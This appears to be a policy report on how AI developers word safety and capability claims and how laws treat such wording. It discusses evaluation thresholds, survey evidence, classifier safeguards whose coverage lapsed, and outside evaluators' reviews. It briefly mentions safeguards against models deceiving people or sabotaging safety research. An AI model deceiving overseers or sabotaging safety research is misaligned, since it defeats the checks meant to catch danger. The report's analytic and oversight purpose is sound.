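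The participants then learned how their imaginary investment had done after five years. This result affected their trust more than a mathematical proof did. Those whose adviser had made money trusted it 1.25 standard deviations more than those whose adviser had lost money, even though the researchers told both groups that market conditions had played a part.

It is hard to say why some studies found an effect and others did not. Pfeuffer's participants judged products with several different grades, which makes the grades easy to notice, while each of Tausch's participants met only one adviser. But in de Almeida and colleagues' first experiment, each person also saw either a label or no label, and trust was still higher with the label. That sample was small and came from social media, so the null result from 520 people deserves at least as much weight.

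More trust isn't necessarily a good result, because a label that raised trust in strong and weak claims alike would leave readers worse off. Pfeuffer's grades did better, since people trusted higher grades more, but the products were imaginary, so nobody could check whether the grades were deserved.

Labels may also affect how people judge things without one. Participants in the study by de Almeida and colleagues trusted unlabelled systems less after seeing a labelled one. Pfeuffer's participants judged unlabelled products about as favourably as those with a middling grade. If a developer calls its chemical safeguards "validated" and doesn't mention biology, some readers may guess that the biological safeguards are weak, and others may guess that they are fairly good.

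Certification can also raise expectations that a system then fails to meet. OwnYourAI summarises a 2026 experiment in which an unreliable AI system fell further short of people's expectations if it was certified, so they lost more trust in it. Tausch and colleagues looked for the same effect and found no clear sign of it.

The largest recent experiment tested warnings rather than certificates. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic AI system, one that tended to flatter and agree with them. Some saw no label. Others saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that the AI was sycophantic, or a warning that also described how this could affect them. The notice did not significantly change how people saw the system. Both warnings made it seem less objective, and the more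 detailed one lowered ratings of its answers by about a seventh of a standard deviation. But the warnings had little effect on how far people followed its advice. Readers can apparently take in a caveat and still act much as they would have without it.

### Whether candour costs trust

Evidence suggests that developers who admit uncertainty lose little of their readers' trust if they express the uncertainty in numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on topics including immigration and global warming. They involved 5,780 people in total and included a preregistered replication with a national sample and a field experiment on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the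 researchers expressed the uncertainty in words. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that numerical uncertainty makes people less confident in the figure, as it should, without reducing their trust in the source.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) reported much the same for COVID-19 statistics, based on an international experiment with 10,519 people. Giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure but did not affect trust in the source. Mentioning uncertainty without saying how much there was could lower trust in both.

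In the poison-gas example, these results favour "at most about 1 in 1,000, for requests like those we tested" over "we believe the risk is low, though some uncertainty remains". They should be applied to AI with some caution, because the experiments mostly used statistics of the kind that public bodies or researchers publish, and a company reporting on its own product may start with less trust. However, Van der Bles warns in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* that people may also react badly if they end up feeling misled by estimates presented as certain.

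### Trained readers and officials

Specialists also disagree about words that nobody has defined, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did over "serious possibility". Undefined terms can therefore be misread even if, as defenders of technical terms could argue, system cards are for specialists.

Readers' professional training can also supply the wrong definition, even if that definition is correct in their own field. A systems engineer may read "validated" in its engineering sense. In machine learning, a "validation set" is a set of examples that developers hold back from training and use to compare versions of a model, so a machine-learning engineer might think that a "validated" safeguard had merely done well on held-back examples.

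Direct comparisons of lay and expert readers are scarce. OwnYourAI summarises interviews in which 15 lay users viewed AI certification more favourably than 15 experts did. Both groups wanted mandatory certification for high-risk systems. The interviews were about opinions of certification, so they don't show which group would read a certificate more accurately.

Officials are the most important readers because they may act on these reports, but nobody seems to have published an experiment on how they read them. In the closest work, *Survey experiments on policymakers' perspectives towards evaluation and experimentation*, Brackin, Fuller and Phipps (2025) registered a plan to test whether people respond differently to "randomised experimentation" and "randomised controlled trials" in research policy. Among the proposals for clearer AI reports, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) summarises each test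 in plain language under three fixed headings: what it measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. Interviewees liked the cards, but systematic usability tests are still to come. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) similarly thought AI labels would help experts and non-experts understand each other, but liking a format is weak evidence of reading it correctly.

The finding that a number beside a word helps readers is the most likely to hold for officials, because it recurred across many countries and languages and doesn't depend on the subject being climate. Officials may consult definitions more often than the public does, since they have advisers and professional reasons to be careful, but the State Department official who misread "serious possibility" was also a careful professional. The results from drivers and shoppers are a weaker guide, because few officials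 will judge a model by a name or a seal alone.

Researchers could run a cheap experiment on officials by giving each member of a legislative staff one of three accounts of the 3,000 failed attempts. The first would call the safeguard "validated", the second would also define the word in an appendix, and the third would state the bound of 1 in 1,000 in the same sentence as the word. The researchers would then ask each person how many harmful answers the test leaves possible in 10 million similar requests. The right answer is about 10,000, and the spread of replies would show how much the definition had helped.

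## Whether the evidence in developers' reports supports their wording

Printing a number beside a word helps readers only if the developer has evidence for both. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind report on dangerous capabilities, they often state the conclusion in one of a few stock phrases, which commit them to very different claims.

| Phrase | Example | What would make the statement false |
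|---|---|---|
| "Rules out" | In May 2025, Anthropic called some of its hacking challenges for Claude Opus 4 effective "rule-out evaluations" | The model has the dangerous ability after all |
| "Does not reach the threshold" | In spring 2025, Google DeepMind placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model's true ability is above the threshold |
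| "No evidence of" | In July 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm | The developer had such evidence |
| "Cannot rule out" | In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices with biological or chemical weapons | The developer's evidence was strong enough to rule it out |
| "Treated as high capability" | In August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry | The developer did not apply the matching safeguards |

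"Rules out" and "does not reach the threshold" describe the model, "no evidence of" and "cannot rule out" describe what the developer knows, and "treated as high capability" describes a decision, so several of these phrases can be true of one model. For example, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology while writing that it had no definitive evidence of the danger.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

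Doubt can be enough to justify safeguards when a developer "cannot rule out" that a model has a dangerous ability, even though the phrase doesn't mean that the model has it. Suppose safeguards against help with biological weapons would cost $10 million, mostly in computing and in legitimate biology questions blocked by mistake, and would prevent $10 billion of expected harm if the model has the ability. They are worth adding whenever the chance that it does is above 1 in 1,000, so the developer can act without knowing whether the chance is 1 percent or 50 percent.

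But the phrase is so broad that it covers both of those figures and nearly everything else. Readers learn that the company is worried enough to act, but not how worried it is. A company that has already added safeguards also has less reason to find out how worried it should be.

### Strong results without an explanation

In mid-2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, compared the companies' conclusions with the test results published alongside them and found that the reports mostly didn't support the conclusions. The main problem was that companies rarely explained why results that often looked strong meant that a model was safe.

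OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would cross its threshold for high risk. It published the results of four biology tests of its o3 model. o3 scored close to the maximum on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why it thought o3 was still below the threshold, or say what result would have changed its mind. It may have had a good reason, for example that written questions don't test laboratory skill.

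Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of dangerous weapons without saying how people had scored on them. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what crossing one would mean. It also repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. That is weak evidence that Sonnet 4 is safe, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, and a less capable model could still be dangerous too.

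Arguments by comparison have continued to draw criticism. Mahajan objected that Anthropic's risk conclusions for Claude Opus 5 were too confident. Anthropic had trained Opus 5 more heavily on biology, so the model could plausibly give more help with biological weapons than the company's Mythos model even if it was worse at programming. Mahajan argued that a model that exceeds the risk levels on every automated test might also exceed them on tests that need human participants, and that a company shouldn't guess those results. Mahajan suggested running a quick test with human participants or, failing that, stating the uncertainty more clearly.

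Stein-Perlman also doubted that the scores reflected the models' full ability. On the same set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and METR measured 0.51, though Anthropic cautioned that the two were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts at each task and got about 0.72. A model that "does not reach the threshold" on the first calculation might reach it on the second. The companies disclosed too little for a systematic comparison, so Stein-Perlman chose striking examples, which are evidence that large errors happen but not of how often they happen.

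Some conclusions looked supported. Google DeepMind's results on hacking were low enough to suggest that its model was not dangerous, even though the company had not said what score it would consider dangerous. Low scores need less explanation than high ones, which is partly why the problem became more serious as models improved and scored higher.

### Claims that rest on safeguards

By late summer 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. Because they could no longer rule out those abilities, they based their safety claims on classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, and on security measures to stop anyone from stealing the models.

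The evidence for these new claims was uneven. Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their classifiers were hard to defeat, though not a complete safety case. Google DeepMind also used classifiers, but its report did not mention that they blocked harmful replies. On security, OpenAI wrote that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks without naming the attackers it had in mind, which left readers no specific claim to dispute. Anthropic named some, including organised cybercriminals, and excluded many of its own insiders. The exclusion is a weakness, but readers could see it and object to it.

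A safeguard that is hard to defeat also offers no protection while it is switched off. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had not covered 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic revised its February assessment of the risk as a result. The new rating was still no higher than "low" (ai.rud.is, 2026, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*).

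Most contractors presumably had no interest in weapons, so the gap may have added little danger. It matters more for what a safeguard claim has to include. Suppose a classifier stops 99 percent of dangerous replies when it is running, but 5 percent of traffic never passes through it. If dangerous requests are spread evenly, the share that gets through is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 ≈ 6 percent

or about six times the 1 percent that a test of the classifier would suggest. Tests by skilled attackers would not reveal the difference, since they would be attacking a classifier that was switched on. A developer who writes that its safeguards are "adequate" therefore needs evidence about coverage as well as strength.

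### The survey behind "very low"

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published that May, METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the report's evidence "inadequate to establish" it.

Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show its limits. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

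The most reassuring answer in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees can't support "very low", because an employee who put the chance at 40 percent would also have chosen it. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Five of them had initially given a different answer. Before making the claim, Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR treated the miscounted reply as a significant issue. It suggested that an accurate sentence would have said that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50 percent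 after follow-up.

Contacting only the people with worrying answers is a problem even if nobody pressures them. Suppose three of the eleven who chose "unlikely" had also misread the question and would otherwise have given a higher figure. Nobody asked them, so only mistakes that made the model look dangerous could be corrected. METR rated this a minor issue and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured anyone, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

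The survey's wording may have influenced the answers too. Its introduction told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their work. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but their tasks had taken about 19 percent longer with the tools.

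Even with better survey answers, Anthropic's argument would have had a gap. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that research could speed up enormously without full automation if AI systems did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate the research, but was "uncertain" whether this was enough to call the risk low.

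METR accepted "very low" because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field. With only Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Some of the other evidence did not exist in February, when Anthropic chose the words "very low", so its published evidence did not yet justify them.

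### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August 2026 Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the new version as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

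In its public risk report that month, Anthropic described AI's effect on its research as a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

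Anthropic's sentence was consistent with its best estimate, but its wording mattered because the threshold was a factor of two. "Not yet" meant that Anthropic was on the safe side of the threshold, while "roughly two" would have meant that it couldn't tell which side it was on. With almost any other threshold, the choice between "less than two" and "roughly two" would have been a matter of taste. If the threshold had been a factor of five, for example, readers would have understood from either phrase that it was a long way off.

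If the figure of 1.97 had the same relative uncertainty as METR's main benchmark estimate that autumn, which had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the true factor was above 2 would be about 46 percent. This assumes that the interval is a 95 percent interval and that the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower the chance somewhat. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would then be only modestly more likely to be true than false. The same wording would also have been accurate if research had sped up by a factor of 1.1, which would have been much less worrying.

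The phrase also left out half of the first condition, because Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting a doubling it hasn't yet observed. "Not yet" describes only the present, and a company whose research was 1.97 times as fast as before, and whose models were still improving, might well expect to reach a doubling soon.

In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Its companion assessment, for which Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, estimated that the speed-up in October was about a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its average progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not be the same as the "fastest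 sustained rate" in Anthropic's policy. If that rate was 20 percent higher than the average, METR's factor of 2 would be only about 1.7 under the policy.

The second condition was also uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase by October 2026, a figure it described as subjective. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the published, redacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

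Anthropic's wording changed quickly that autumn. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before the post. "At least 1.5" and "not yet 2" are compatible, but the first phrase encourages readers to imagine higher figures and the second lower ones. The company's statements about the threshold itself appear below, and the November ones come from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

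| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Research was faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | It was "plausible" that the factor exceeded 2 |
| Early November | Amended share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
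| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements appeared a day apart and seem to contradict each other. Zinner points out that both can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go. Few readers would work this out from either document alone. The system card states the uncertainty alongside the claim, unlike the public sentence in August. AP (2026) reported METR's finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, which gives an approximate figure in about as many words as Anthropic had used for "not yet".

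### Proposed rules for reporting

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, contains 28 criteria. An assessor gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Several criteria are relevant to wording. For each test, a developer should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. It should also state what evidence would falsify its overall conclusions and describe any notable disagreement about how to interpret the results.

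In one of the standard's model answers, an imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60 percent on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. People with an undergraduate science education score 60 percent, and the test is probably easier than real laboratory work, so a model that can't match them is unlikely to have the skill. A score of 60 percent or more would be only slight evidence that the model has it, and the developer would need to run further tests. This explanation gives "rules out" a definite meaning and shows readers that a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. The reports that Stein-Perlman criticised lacked such an explanation.

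STREAM scores measure the quality of reporting, not of the tests, so a developer could score well by fully describing a useless test. The standard's rationale for this is that readers can then see that the test was useless. If some details are too dangerous to publish, a developer can show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement about them.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose stronger rules for papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They describe an "evidential inversion", in which researchers who report an ordinary image-recognition result usually publish enough for others to repeat it, while companies that call a powerful model safe enough to release often publish little more than a summary. They cite an index of AI companies' transparency that gave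 the sector an average of 40 out of 100 in 2025.

Under the proposal, authors would list every safety claim in a paper and describe its scope, including which version of the model they tested, in what setting, with which safeguards running, and what uncertainty remains. Each claim would fall into one of three tiers:

- **Public:** the authors release enough material for anyone to repeat the evaluation.
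- **Controlled:** a confidential panel examines the material and publishes a statement on whether it is adequate.
- **Restricted:** not even a confidential panel can see the material, so the authors must narrow the claim.

The restricted tier is the most relevant to wording. Authors could mention a claim in this tier as background, but could not use it to support phrases such as "below threshold" or "mitigations adequate". In the paper's invented example, a company that has monitored its model for 90 days and seen no escalating incidents may report this as context but not as a reason for release.

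An obvious objection is that companies would publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that if a company can't show its evidence even to a confidential panel, that is informative about its claim. This answer is persuasive for research papers, but developers make their most important safety claims in system cards and risk reports, which are never submitted to conferences. The panel would also review at most five papers a year at first. The tiers may be more useful to outside evaluators, who already examine private evidence and could state the tier of each claim a company makes.

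### Whether the wording is secondary

These proposals are mostly about information, and one could conclude that the choice of words hardly matters. Readers can correct a badly chosen word themselves if a developer publishes its results, sets its thresholds in advance and lets outsiders check its work. Without any of these measures, careful wording won't help and may make weak evidence look respectable. Time spent choosing between "low" and "very low" would be better spent on tests.

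There is evidence that outside checks can add confidence that wording can't. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR asked the company a set of questions about its testing and training, which METR called an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its own results were not misleading, although METR had to rely on OpenAI to answer truthfully.

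METR's review in May mostly supports this view. "Very low" turned out to be a reasonable description of the risk, and replacing it with "low" would not have fixed a survey whose lowest answer was "below 50 percent". The remedies were a better survey and other kinds of evidence. Disclosure also helped, because Anthropic had already published that five people first answered differently. An outside check then found the miscounted reply, and Anthropic was expected to correct the report. But some of the faults were in the wording. A vague answer option and a leading table heading weakened the evidence before Anthropic drew any conclusion from it, and "none of the participants believed" was inaccurate regardless of the survey's quality.

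The November case is harder to reconcile with the idea that wording is secondary. Anthropic had set a numerical threshold in advance, and an outside evaluator read the private report and objected to the phrase. Both safeguards worked as intended, yet the public had only "not yet by a factor of 2" for about twelve weeks, from mid-August until METR's review. Readers couldn't correct the phrase because they didn't have the figures, and wording matters most when readers can't see the evidence. Anthropic couldn't easily have defended the phrase as protecting commercial secrets, because "roughly two" would have revealed hardly any more to a competitor.

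Setting the threshold in advance also left open what Anthropic should conclude if its estimate was too close to 2 to tell whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had already answered a similar question about biological weapons in 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger. If it had applied the same rule to automated research in August 2026, the word "plausible" in its private report would have been enough for it to treat the threshold as met.

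## What laws require developers to say and what they punish

Whether a company is penalised for a phrase like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" depends on which law applies. Some rules let a developer proceed only after it has reached a favourable conclusion, which gives it a reason to claim more than its tests show. Under rules that punish false or misleading statements, it has a reason to claim less, or to write nothing that anyone could check.

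### The European requirement to find the risk acceptable

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its intended purpose. The risk that remains after safeguards must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider then signs a declaration of conformity stating that the system meets the Act's requirements.

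This is formally a claim of verification, because the provider declares that the system meets a written list of requirements. But an engineer could not test the system against several of those requirements, such as the one for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider may carry out the assessment itself for most kinds of high-risk system. The declaration therefore mixes results that other people could check with the provider's own judgements. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

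Companies that publish system cards are mostly affected by the Act's rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act requires developers to evaluate these models by methods "reflecting the state of the art" and to assess and reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance. Signatories undertake to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are "determined to be acceptable", a determination the Act itself doesn't require.

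The code leaves the standard to the developer, who has to define levels of risk in advance, justify them and add a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. In the poison-gas example, a developer that treats 1 success in 1,000 attempts as the limit and adds a tenfold margin needs a bound of 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 clean attempts instead of 3,000. But the code sets no minimum margin, and a developer that chose 10 percent would need only about 3,300.

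Of the texts considered here that are already in force, the code puts the clearest pressure on developers to make stronger claims. A signatory must determine that a model's risk is acceptable before releasing it, so it can't stop at "we don't know". It can add safeguards, as several developers did in 2025, hold the model back, or persuade itself that its evidence is stronger than it is. The code makes such self-persuasion harder by requiring a report to the EU's AI Office that justifies the conclusion and describes the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would fail. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act, including by giving it misleading information, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

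### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and must comply with it. With each new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law does not require it to conclude that a risk is acceptable or low. A developer that had followed its framework could meet the summary requirement by reporting that 3,000 attempts had produced no harmful answer and that it did not know what this implied for 10 million requests.

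The law forbids developers to make any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers would usually fall outside the ban.

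A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". A manager who sincerely believed a model was safe because nobody had tested it would meet the first condition but probably not the second. The exemption was added late, and an analysis by the California State Assembly lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

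How the ban would apply to the 3,000 attempts depends on how the developer words the result. "None of 3,000 attempts succeeded" is true, although it could mislead if the developer left out that every request was blunt. "The model cannot give this answer" would be false if the model later gave it, and the test alone would be poor grounds for the claim. "We validated the safeguard" is harder to judge, since it could be true in the engineering sense and false in the everyday one. SB 53 defines about fifteen terms but not "misleading", so a court would have to decide which sense counts.

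Anthropic's claim that none of its 16 survey participants believed a model met the threshold was inaccurate, because one of them had never directly answered. That looks like an honest mistake, and a court would also have to consider whether it was material. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" matched the company's central estimate, so any argument would be about what it left out. No court has considered such a case. SB 53 allows developers to redact the documents they publish under the law, for instance to protect trade secrets, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could therefore compare it with the public wording.

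### The complaint about OpenAI's framework

The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns what a company's own promise means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from doing things like deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the model had reached the "high risk" threshold and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

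OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work autonomously over long periods. It had set out this reading in the safety report it published with the model. Only California's attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, and no court has ruled on which reading is right.

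A law that holds companies to their own promises gives an advantage to companies whose promises are vague. If a framework clearly required the safeguards for every high-risk model, anyone could establish a breach by comparing two dates, but an ambiguous sentence gives the company a defence. A careful lawyer might therefore advise against exact thresholds.

Two things weaken that incentive. The ambiguity didn't protect OpenAI from the accusation, and the company has now published an interpretation that it would find awkward to abandon. SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore commit to an exact number and relax it later, as long as it does so publicly.

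### New York's two versions

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, required companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised this requirement because it would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect them. Under such a rule, a developer could describe its evidence honestly and still break the law by releasing the model.

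New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It closely follows California's law. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with a model, covering such things as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

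The amendment also changed what the state would have to prove about a false statement. The earlier version, as summarised by National Law Review, covered falsehoods and seriously misleading claims or omissions in the documents that the act required, but only if the developer made them "knowingly". A company that had never run the relevant test could have answered that it didn't know its claim was false. The amended wording on compliance with frameworks, as described by the law firm Davis Polk, exempts statements only if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Ignorance is then an excuse only when it is reasonable, which is a better rule for claims about tests. However, the earlier version named omissions and California's wording does not. A partly true statement can still count as misleading under California's wording, but it is harder to punish a developer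 for saying nothing.

The penalties in New York and California are small. New York's legislature had sought $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final figures are substantially lower and closer to California's maximum of $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005 percent of revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million.

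### Consumer protection and the ordinary meaning

The cases that have gone furthest against AI companies' safety statements rest on much older laws. American consumer protection law doesn't mention catastrophic risk or frameworks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it nationally, treats a statement as deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The consultant Markus Brinsa applies this test to AI in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026). He argues that words such as "sandboxed" and "monitored" can be harmless in one setting and a testable product claim in another. Telling a corporate customer that AI agents run in contained environments might be advertising, while telling a model that it has no internet access is not.

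Under this test, a word's everyday meaning counts for more than its technical one. A developer that advertised a "verified" model would get little help from the engineering definition if reasonable customers had never seen it. The result might differ for a document that only engineers read, because the FTC considers whom a company is addressing.

The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. Under its 1984 policy on advertising, it expects phrases like "tests prove" to have "at least the advertised level of substantiation". "Validated" could well count as such a phrase. If so, a developer would need to have done the work customers reasonably took the word to mean before using it, and good evidence found later would not be enough. In May 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's "very low" rating partly because of evidence that did not exist when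 Anthropic chose those words in February. Under a rule like this, that evidence would not have counted.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the demands cover security incidents, safeguarding practices, privacy policies and marketing materials, and that the agency plans to make executives testify.

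The FTC has accused nobody so far. When Brinsa wrote in early October, the agency had not said which products it was examining or whether it was considering a deception case, an unfairness case or both. An unfairness case requires evidence of substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, so a company could face one without having said anything false. The agency also plans to ask METR for information. It could then use an evaluator's private notes on the strength of a developer's evidence to judge whether the developer's public words were reasonable.

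Some states have gone further by suing OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated lawsuits in state courts (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026), so eight courts could reach different answers. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and has encouraged people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI failed to disclose known risks adequately. Florida had filed a similar case in June. Among other things, it asks a court to make OpenAI stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to the privacy group EPIC, and seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

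The states allege, among other things, that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). To decide this, a court would have to determine what customers took "adequate" testing to mean and then compare that with what OpenAI did. Thousands of tests of whether ChatGPT helps with weapons would not rebut the allegation if parents had understood the company to be testing long conversations with unhappy teenagers.

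OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. In August it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections, though the states doubt that this version is any less dangerous. The lawsuits may be based entirely on events before then. No court has decided whether OpenAI's statements were false or misled anyone, or whether the product caused the harms.

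Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated. This would go well beyond correcting a misleading statement. OpenAI would have to prove that the models are aligned, and a lack of evidence that they are misaligned would not be enough.

### Who has to prove what before a release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that were before Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. By contrast, under a draft Anthropic circulated in October, the government could stop a model only by petitioning a federal court and explaining in detail why the model posed a risk.

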